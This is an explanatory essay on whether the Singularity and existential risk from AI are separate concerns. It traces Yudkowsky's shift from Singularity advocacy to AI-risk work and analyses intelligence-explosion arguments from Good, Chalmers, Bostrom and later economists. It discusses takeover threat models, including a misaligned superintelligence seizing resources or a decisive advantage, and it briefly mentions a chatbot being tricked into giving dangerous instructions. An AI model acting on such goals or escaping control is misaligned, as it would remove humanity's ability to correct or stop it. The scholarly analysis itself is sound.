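# The Singularity and existential risk from AI: whether they are one concern or two

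## What the Singularity, existential risk and alignment mean

The Singularity is a hypothetical time when technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes so fast or so strange that it transforms human affairs. Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes away its control of the future. Alignment means that an AI system has the goals its makers intend. Some people look forward to a Singularity and fear little from it, while others fear AI but think the Singularity is a fantasy. Still, the three ideas often appear in the same books and are easily combined into one story, in which machines improve themselves past human understanding and then destroy humanity unless someone has aligned them in time.

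Three overlapping groups did much to join the ideas. Rationalists, a community around the web forum LessWrong, study errors in human reasoning and try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

### Three schools

The word "Singularity" has never had one agreed meaning. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted its uses into three schools in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). He described a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim for each school.

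The core claim of the accelerating-change school is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, while people intuitively expect the future to bring roughly as much change as the past did. The school's best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), defines the Singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, which would give the twenty-first century something like 20,000 years of progress at the pace of its first years. The school's strong claim is that such curves are smooth enough to predict when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

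The core claim of the event-horizon school is that technology will soon produce something smarter than people, and that this will make the future different in kind. Its advocate is the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term "Singularity". The school's strong claim is that nobody can see past that point. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it does. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways the smarter mind might arrive: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, apparently to refer to ordinary technical progress rather than superhuman intellect.

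The intelligence-explosion school, whose advocates are Yudkowsky and the statistician I. J. Good, starts from the idea that intelligence produces technology. If technology can in turn produce greater intelligence, the output of the process becomes its input.

Only the intelligence explosion has a definite mechanism. Saying that technology "feeds on itself" describes a tendency but doesn't specify which part of technology speeds up which. A plain exponential also has no special moment. Kurzweil puts the turning point near the "knee of the curve", but where an exponential appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph, and he grants that the growth rates stay finite throughout. The event-horizon thesis is largely about what people can know. It would hold whichever of Vinge's four routes led to the smarter mind, even if that mind never built another.

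In his strong version of the self-improvement loop, Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. One improvement then leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in all. If *k* is 0.5, the total settles at 2, and if *k* is 0.9, it settles at 10, so in both cases the process dies out. If *k* stays above 1, the total grows until something physical stops it. The strong version therefore depends on *k* staying above 1, and a sceptic can dispute that specific claim.

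Yudkowsky complained that people mix the schools together. Their core claims support each other, but their strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the claim that the future is then unpredictable and the claim that progress then jumps to a faster pace. In practice the schools overlap. Vinge expected smarter entities to create still smarter ones on ever shorter timescales, which is Good's idea, and called this "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity in every careful account, but also found that the name covers two different subjects. One is machines that outgrow people, which writers often treat as a threat. The other is people who enhance themselves, which writers usually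 treat as a triumph. The alignment problem belongs to the machine version, because an enhanced person already has human goals, good or bad.

### Good's argument and its proviso

Good had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, Good (1966) reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
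2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are close to true by definition. The argument depends mainly on the inference to the fourth, which assumes that the designers improve at least as fast as better machines become harder to design. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later rebuilt the argument with more explicit premises.

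The filmmaker Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, noticed that people who quote the passage almost always leave out the proviso in the fifth step. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, for example, ends the quotation at "need ever make". Leaving out the proviso makes the forecast sound unconditionally favourable, when the favourable outcome depends on how the machine is disposed towards people. Good did not suppose that people would know how to control the machine, so it would have to be willing to teach them.

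Good saw the difficulty early. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes his 1959 remarks on whether an intelligence explosion would lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which is essentially what is now called alignment. His 1965 paper nevertheless opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he still expected such machines but had changed his mind about whether they would be good for humanity. In a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to keep the machines from taking over.

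### Superintelligence and takeoff

Most writers now say "superintelligence" where Good said "ultraintelligent machine". They mean AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify. A machine might reach this level by thinking faster than humans or by thinking better. Vinge thought speed was the lesser achievement. He suggested that a dog's mind run very fast might still have no human insight after a thousand years of experience.

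Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI does the research that makes better AI, driving an intelligence explosion. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, alignment researchers no longer use the word "singularity" much, and they now discuss much of what it covered in terms of takeoff.

A takeoff can be fast or slow, and it can be continuous or discontinuous, depending on whether capability jumps. The older terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff blur these distinctions, but a continuous takeoff can be fast and a discontinuous one can be slow. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts what he calls a slow takeoff, yet he expects it to end in hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes six,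 then three, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This growth is continuous but becomes extremely fast. Conversely, a laboratory could stumble on a method that abruptly lifts its system from just below human level to somewhat above it, and then need thirty years to reach superintelligence. A jump deprives people of practice on slightly weaker systems, while speed deprives them of time to respond. Either could also give someone a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor, human or machine, to dominate all others.

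The mechanism of takeoff is a separate question from its speed. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that humans improving AI in the ordinary way may produce large enough leaps before recursive self-improvement gets going, while Christiano expects a slow takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely.

### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) graded risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A decade-long world tyranny would be global but endurable, because humanity could recover. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom argued that trial and error is useless against such a risk because no one recovers from the bad outcome.

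In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is therefore only one case, alongside unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and unrecoverable dystopia. All three involve lock-in, which generally means the fixing of institutions, values or power for so long that later generations cannot change them. Ord describes every existential catastrophe as getting stuck with a bad set of futures. According to a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, humanity could therefore lose its potential slowly and without anybody noticing.

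One of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, the "crunch", covers futures in which human life goes on but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman, by which he means a society of highly enhanced beings. Ord likewise counts permanently giving up further technology as an existential catastrophe, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. On these definitions, never reaching a radical transformation such as the Singularity could be an existential catastrophe, as could dying out in one. Whether readers accept this will depend on how much they value such a future, which they can't learn from a forecast.

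### Alignment

Alignment has the least settled definition of the three terms. A common definition, given in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intend. But scientists still largely cannot tell what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. Much research therefore uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

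The thinner version of alignment leaves out the situation behind the fear of existential risk, in which a system has enough power to disregard its makers. Researchers can check behaviour only in situations they can set up, and nobody can safely set up that one. If misaligned systems used such power to gain control of the world against human wishes, that would be an AI takeover. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out several versions. On the thinnest, a system is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it, and aligning it just means making it better at them. Anyone who uses "alignment" that way will have trouble even stating the worry about a very capable machine with the wrong goals.

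Alignment also requires deciding what to align a system with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses a list of candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Suppose someone tells an assistant to clear her calendar. Her instruction covers every entry, but she intends only to free the afternoon, and it is in her interest to keep her three o'clock hospital appointment. Engineering cannot settle which of these the machine should serve, and the choice is harder when many people are involved. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 alignment papers, finds that the field has under-examined what human values are and whose values should count. Alignment is therefore a normative problem as well as a technical one. A tyrant's perfectly obedient machine counts as aligned under the plain definition,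 because that definition refers to what the makers intend.

### A forecast, an evaluation and a problem

The three terms refer to different kinds of thing. The Singularity is a forecast, and Kurzweil calls his version "neither utopian nor dystopian". Existential risk involves judging which futures would lose most of what humanity could have had. Alignment is a problem that people may or may not solve. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) combine all three in the claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. The forecast is the same in both cases, but whether the outcome is good or bad depends on control.

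An explosion may or may not happen, and AI may or may not be aligned, which gives four combinations:

- Explosion, aligned. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined properly motivated machines that advance medicine in giant strides every month, and then have to advise on the overpopulation and unemployment that they have caused.
- Explosion, misaligned. In an example of Bostrom's, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.
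- No explosion, aligned. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. People would then have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up, translating and the like.
- No explosion, misaligned. Christiano has described a world that hands more and more decisions to AI systems pursuing measurable stand-ins for what people want. Convergence Analysis counts this as an existential catastrophe, although there may be no moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Christiano does expect an explosion, but this story can run without one.

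Misalignment and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. A chatbot that a user tricks into writing dangerous instructions is not behaving as its developer intended, but humanity's potential survives. An AI that obeys a tyrant could end that potential without being misaligned.

### Three senses of "distinct"

Calling the Singularity and existential risk from AI distinct concerns might mean that they are logically independent, so either could happen without the other. The four combinations make a good case for that, but it is a weak result because one could still make the other more likely. Earthquakes and city fires are logically independent too, yet an earthquake makes a fire much more likely because it breaks gas pipes. An intelligence explosion could similarly make an AI catastrophe much more likely.

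Saying that the Singularity and existential risk are two concerns might instead mean that they call for different action. Muehlhauser and Salamon recommend ways to make a controlled intelligence explosion more likely relative to an uncontrolled one. For anyone who accepts their premises, preparing for the Singularity and reducing existential risk are largely the same work. Someone who expects a gradual loss of control without an intelligence explosion has reason to work on other things, such as which decisions a government hands to machines. These two people could still agree on whether the Singularity and existential risk are logically independent.

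It might also mean that they happen at different times. Many longtermists accept the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives a limited period. This raises the question of whether a Singularity would come during that period or end it. The answer depends partly on how one dates a catastrophe. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as dating it from the point of no return rather than from when the damage occurs. By that rule, if a company released a misaligned system that nobody could correct or recall, the catastrophe would date from the release, even if the system did no visible harm until an intelligence explosion years later.

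## How a movement for the Singularity became a movement about AI risk

The change from wanting a Singularity to fearing misaligned AI happened largely in Yudkowsky's writings. He published his plans as he made them and later published accounts of why they had been wrong, so readers can follow the change fairly closely.

### Hurrying towards the Singularity

Yudkowsky first came across the word "Singularity" in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalls deciding immediately how he would spend the rest of his life. He was seventeen when he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" a few months later, in November 1996. His mailing-list announcement of it, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), offered readers an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

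People who shared this goal called themselves Singularitarians. The word had originally meant someone who believes in a Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined it to mean someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. He traced the movement's ideas to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and to Extropianism, a strongly individualist branch of transhumanism. A Singularitarian had to want the Singularity for everyone. This requirement excluded anyone who hoped to upload her own mind first and leave the rest of humanity behind, but it did not exclude someone who expected the Singularity to exterminate all of humanity, herself included.

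Yudkowsky already feared human extinction at this point, but from nanotechnology, which he thought would lead to a very short planetwide war. He reasoned that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could only choose which came first. A superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also argued that more people would die if it were delayed, since 150,000 people die every day, and that a ban would push the research towards rogue states and terrorists. He considered what he called a "Shiva-Singularity", in which any superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity. He thought people might still share the goal of creating it, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

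Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned this into a programme to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself until it was much more intelligent. He wanted it by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He set these deadlines so that the AI would arrive before nanotechnology, and didn't claim they were the most likely dates. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, and an industry would grow up around it because it made programming cheaper. He wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI, or evade it if it passed. He thought certain laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

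The plan also called for a non-profit organisation, and on 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant roughly what "aligned" means now, so the institute was aware of the alignment problem from the start. But Yudkowsky later said that at the time he treated friendliness as something you did just to be sure.

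### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

This hurry made sense only if a superintelligence would probably turn out well. Yudkowsky's early argument for that was that there is nothing to lose by building one. If moral value exists, a superintelligence will probably discover it, and if it doesn't, a world in which the AI kills everyone is no worse than the present one.

Both halves of the dilemma have a gap. A machine could discover what is right without being moved to do it, just as a thief may know that stealing is wrong and still steal. And even if there are no moral facts, people still care about things, such as whether their children live.

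Yudkowsky gave up the argument in stages. In the revised edition of his *Principles*, dated 19 April 2001, he wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer claimed to know whether such ethics would look to humans like kindness and love. The day before, the institute had released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, its first full framework for designing an AI with good goals. So he was working on how to give a machine good goals while still thinking that very high intelligence would probably produce them anyway.

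In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how he lost the rest of the belief. In 2002 he had been comparing natural selection with human intelligence, which both produce complicated designs but work very differently. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a mindless physical effect that forced a certain outcome, and so forced whatever earlier events would lead to it. He saw that all three narrow the future to a small range of possible outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

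This change of vocabulary removed an assumption. When Yudkowsky thought of an AI as an agent with goals, he could imagine it wondering whether its goals were wise, or realising that its programmers had meant something else. There is no reason to expect either from a process that simply steers the future. Where it steers depends on how it ranks outcomes, and in principle that ranking could be anything. Yudkowsky later concluded that the goal system he had designed for an AI in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for nothing. Roughly, it would have converted everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

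His memoir is weaker evidence about dates than about reasons. He wrote it years afterwards and admits that he isn't sure of the order of events. One reader who had been following him at the time remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier than he did, and the documents from 2001 give that memory some support.

In the discussion under the post, a commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimisation process of this kind, and that he had seen no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't fit the model, but thought the insight stood. The insight shows that great intelligence and terrible goals can go together, but how likely they are to do so depends on how people build the machines.

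In 1996 Yudkowsky had wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls realising that he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented that making an AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first was unlikely to win the race. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no point in getting there faster unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome.

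Yudkowsky put his new view to an academic audience in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. He imagines someone arguing that a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to build them. People make the same mistake when they infer that AI will cure diseases, or kill everyone, because it could. The chapter still treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility, but Yudkowsky had revised his view of what would follow from one if nobody had worked out how to give the machine good goals.

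### The new name

The institute moved in the same direction before it changed its name. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, uses "Singularity" as another name for Good's intelligence explosion and states that the institute aims to reduce the risk of such an explosion causing a catastrophe.

Many outsiders took "Singularity" to mean something else. In 2006 the institute and Kurzweil launched an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. Kurzweil was also the driving force behind Singularity University, founded in 2008 to teach and encourage new technology. *The Singularity Wars*, an outside commentator's short history of these organisations, concludes that the university and the institute had almost nothing to do with each other except the word "Singularity".

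In early 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI explained that Singularity University had acquired the Summit the previous December, and that the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two brands. It chose a very general name after researchers said, in market research, that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI said its mission had not changed.

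That was the stated reason, but some of the institute's people had found the word embarrassing before the sale. One of them, asking supporters for alternative names, described a potential donor who had sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, which the summary did not mention. A friend in Britain avoided the word when talking about AI risk because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version was "a bit mental". One supporter had watched a distinguished academic dismiss the institute because of its name. Others wanted to keep the name, partly because it attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas. Suggested replacements included the Center for AI Safety and the I. J. Good Institute.

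*The Singularity Wars* suggests that the new name allowed the institute to drop two taboo terms at once, because "artificial intelligence" had also had a bad reputation in the software industry since the early 1990s. This is an outsider's inference, and MIRI did not give it as a reason. The institute did need another name because the university had paid for the brand, so the earlier embarrassment doesn't make the official explanation a pretext. The simplest reading is that the sale gave the institute an occasion to make a change that some of its people already wanted.

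Yudkowsky stopped using the word "Singularity" but kept the idea of an intelligence explosion. As early as 2000, he wrote in a letter to a programming magazine that people were using the word for the rushing pace of technological change, which was not its historical meaning (reposted in Yudkowsky, 2001). On his website, he says the term has picked up "unsavory connotations" and tells readers to forget it, then turns to Good's intelligence explosion. His technical report from the year of the renaming is called *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013).

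### Into effective altruism and longtermism

From 2006 Yudkowsky spent much of his time blogging about how to reason well, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* who had read the institute's board minutes describes this shift away from AI as deliberate. Writing about technology had not attracted enough people who could think sensibly about the future, so Yudkowsky first built a community around good thinking, partly to recruit people to work on AI risk. The institute returned to AI once that community existed.

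Effective altruists asked a different question, whether the institute was a good use of money. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, examined it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He first restated the institute's argument that a very capable AI will probably try to maximise some measure of value, and that humans will not be able to stop it from reshaping the world to do so. According to this argument, human values are a tiny subset of the possible ones, so unless its designers take great care, the AI will have the wrong values and will essentially wipe out humanity. The argument does not depend on Kurzweil's curves.

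Karnofsky was not persuaded that the institute deserved donations. He later led Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, and his view of the subject changed. According to the *Timeline*, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explained how a machine might outgrow human control. The wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which is hostile to both men, notes that Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements and quotes him in the text. But Bostrom came to the subject through his own earlier work on existential risks of all kinds. Early in the book he says he will avoid the word "singularity" because people use it in too many senses and it has acquired techno-utopian associations.

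Ord, who helped found effective altruism, made AI part of a general case for protecting the long-term future. *The Precipice* (2020) lists AI with nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers of an unusually risky period. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over the next century, its highest estimate for any single risk. A longtermist could come to worry about AI through this argument without ever having hoped for a Singularity.

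A few writers have kept the old label. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* says that its author has "singularitarian" printed on his business card and that he hopes more people will adopt the label.

### The TESCREAL critique

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, modern cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Modern cosmism looks forward to humanity spreading through space and merging with its technology.) In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they argue that these ideologies form one bundle, which grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. They claim that its adherents use the threat of human extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects, including the attempt to build AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. In their view, those who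 want to speed up AI development and those who fear AI belong to the same movement, and both distract the public from present harms such as biased algorithms and environmental damage.

Much of the record supports these critics. Yudkowsky wrote the Singularitarians' statement of principles, named transhumanism and Extropianism as its ancestors, and went on to found the main rationalist website. The institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conference in 2004 and 2005. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations to the institute in 2005–06 and supported it for years afterwards, and effective altruists later funded it too. *The Plan to Singularity* even fits the critics' most serious charge quite well, since in it Yudkowsky used a threat of extinction from nanotechnology as a reason to build a self-improving AI quickly and to resist regulation. Some people who fear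 AI still argue in a similar way that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever happens, so careful people had better build it first.

Critics of the acronym reply that it lumps together people who have little in common. Oliver Habryka, of LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, despite supposedly being allied with them. Ozy Brennan, in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected to treating the seven movements as a single bloc. Many effective altruists mainly want to help the global poor and were astonished to be linked to eugenics. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes went further and called the idea a conspiracy theory that groups together philosophies with incompatible tenets. These replies are more convincing about the movements at the edges of the group than about those at its centre, which repeatedly involve the same few people and donors.

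A better reply is to accept that the two concerns have a common ancestry but deny that this makes them one. Astronomy and astrology grew up together, and Kepler practised both, but the orbits of the planets don't depend on whether horoscopes work. Likewise, whether machines will improve themselves explosively is a separate question from whether misaligned machines could ruin humanity's future. Yudkowsky himself kept much the same forecast while reversing his view of how it would turn out, which he could not have done if the two claims were one. By 2023 he was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development.

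Gebru and Torres could accept all this, because much of their complaint is about how people use these ideas, and people can misuse a true claim. The shared history also matters for anyone impressed by how many clever people fear AI. If a hundred of them got the fear from the same few authors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. Agreement from people outside the bundle would be stronger evidence, and a few of them did raise the fear first. Good was asking about extermination in 1959, and Vinge subtitled his 1993 essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", years before there was a Singularity Institute or a rationalist community to learn the fear from.

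## The case for and against an intelligence explosion

Good's argument works only if each generation of machines improves on the last by enough. Philosophers and economists have since tried to work out how much is enough, and whether AI research is likely to produce improvements that large.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split Good's reasoning into premises so that an opponent has to say which one is false. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is about as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues as follows:

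1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a general loss of interest, stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is much more cautious than Kurzweil's or Vinge's forecasts.

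Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. Someone could reply that the brain isn't wholly mechanical, or that evolution got extraordinarily lucky. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

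The second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods of making a human-level mind can't be improved to make a more intelligent one. Sexual reproduction is one such method, and copying a brain is another, since a more exact copy would be no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can usually improve a learning method, so an AI made in either of these ways would probably have a better successor soon.

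The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, every generation still improves on the last, yet none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer, which is well short of superintelligence.

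Chalmers thought the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, which an average person would not have done. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show whether returns will hold up over a long series of improvements. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers. Both replies seem right, and they leave the third premise unproven, but they don't show that returns will fall too fast.

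The argument requires some ability that machines can use to build machines with more of it, such as programming, and a link from that ability to others that people care about, such as science or warfare. It does not require intelligence to be a single thing. Chalmers therefore lists three kinds of obstacle. Structural obstacles prevent any ability from increasing itself in this way, and diminishing returns are the most serious of these. Correlation obstacles break the link between abilities, so that machines become superb programmers but remain mediocre at everything else. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. He thought these were the most serious of the three kinds, and that the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to go on, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor was not in its own interest.

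He also separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. Suppose computers are designed by programs running on them, and computer speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, as in Christiano's hyperbolic growth, so in theory speed becomes infinite after four years. In principle, the machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. But if both explosions happened together, even modest gains in intelligence could come very quickly.

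### Bostrom's growth model

Bostrom put the question in terms of two quantities. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to produce one more unit of intelligence. In the form that Thorstad quotes:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose that a machine works on its own improvement and that its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, where *k* is just a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time that might be quite long. Bostrom's more dramatic case assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/*I*. Dividing by 1/*I* is the same as multiplying by *I*, so now:

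d*I*/d*t* = *kI*²

If intelligence starts at *I*₀, the solution is *I* = *I*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*), where *T* = 1/(*kI*₀). At time *T* the denominator reaches zero and intelligence becomes infinite. If *T* is 18 months, intelligence doubles by month 9 and reaches a thousand times its starting level when a thousandth of the time remains, about 13 hours before the end of month 18. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but we can't use it to work out when.

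Bostrom's figures are slightly different. His machine doubles in intelligence after 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures follow if people keep doing research at a constant rate and initially contribute as much as the machine does. The equation is d*I*/d*t* = *k*(*c* + *I*)*I*, where *c* is the human effort and equals *I*₀. The first doubling takes 18 × log₂(4/3) months, or about 7.5. It comes earlier than month 9 because people do a large share of the work at first, though the machine later does almost all of it.

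The explosion in this model comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. Bostrom based this assumption on Moore's law, the observation that computer hardware doubles in capacity every couple of years. He supposed that a roughly constant design effort had been doubling the capacity of systems every 18 months. If so, the same effort adds one unit in the first period, two in the second and four in the third, so each unit takes less effort than the last.

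But the effort was not constant. According to an economic study that Thorstad cites, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and transistor counts kept doubling only because companies added more people and money. Thorstad also denies that intelligence doubled along with the hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising over this period, whereas Bostrom's argument needed it to fall.

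### How fast each improvement gets harder

Thorstad's correction of Bostrom does not settle the matter. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add a unit of intelligence, and each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before, so a doubling can take more work than the last even if each unit takes less. An explosion does need recalcitrance to fall, but it can fall much more slowly than Bostrom assumed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) worked out how much harder research can get before the feedback loop stops sustaining itself. They consider AI software, meaning everything in a system except its hardware, including its training methods and data. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful cognitive work, for example because they can run twice as many copies of the system.

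Here *r* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To double software once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the work done per month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

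| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1, 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35 months |
| 1 | the same | 1, 1, 1 and 1 month |
| 0.5 | twice | 1, 2, 4 and 8 months |

When *r* is 2, each doubling takes 41% more work than the last, and infinitely many of them still fit into about three and a half months. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the researchers can run two copies on the same chips. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies finish them in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, the number of copies in this model becomes infinite after eight months. If the next doubling takes six papers instead, and the one after that takes eighteen, the time per doubling grows from two months to three and then four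 and a half, and progress keeps slowing. Good ideas become harder to find in both cases, but doublings take longer and longer only if each requires more than twice as much work as the last.

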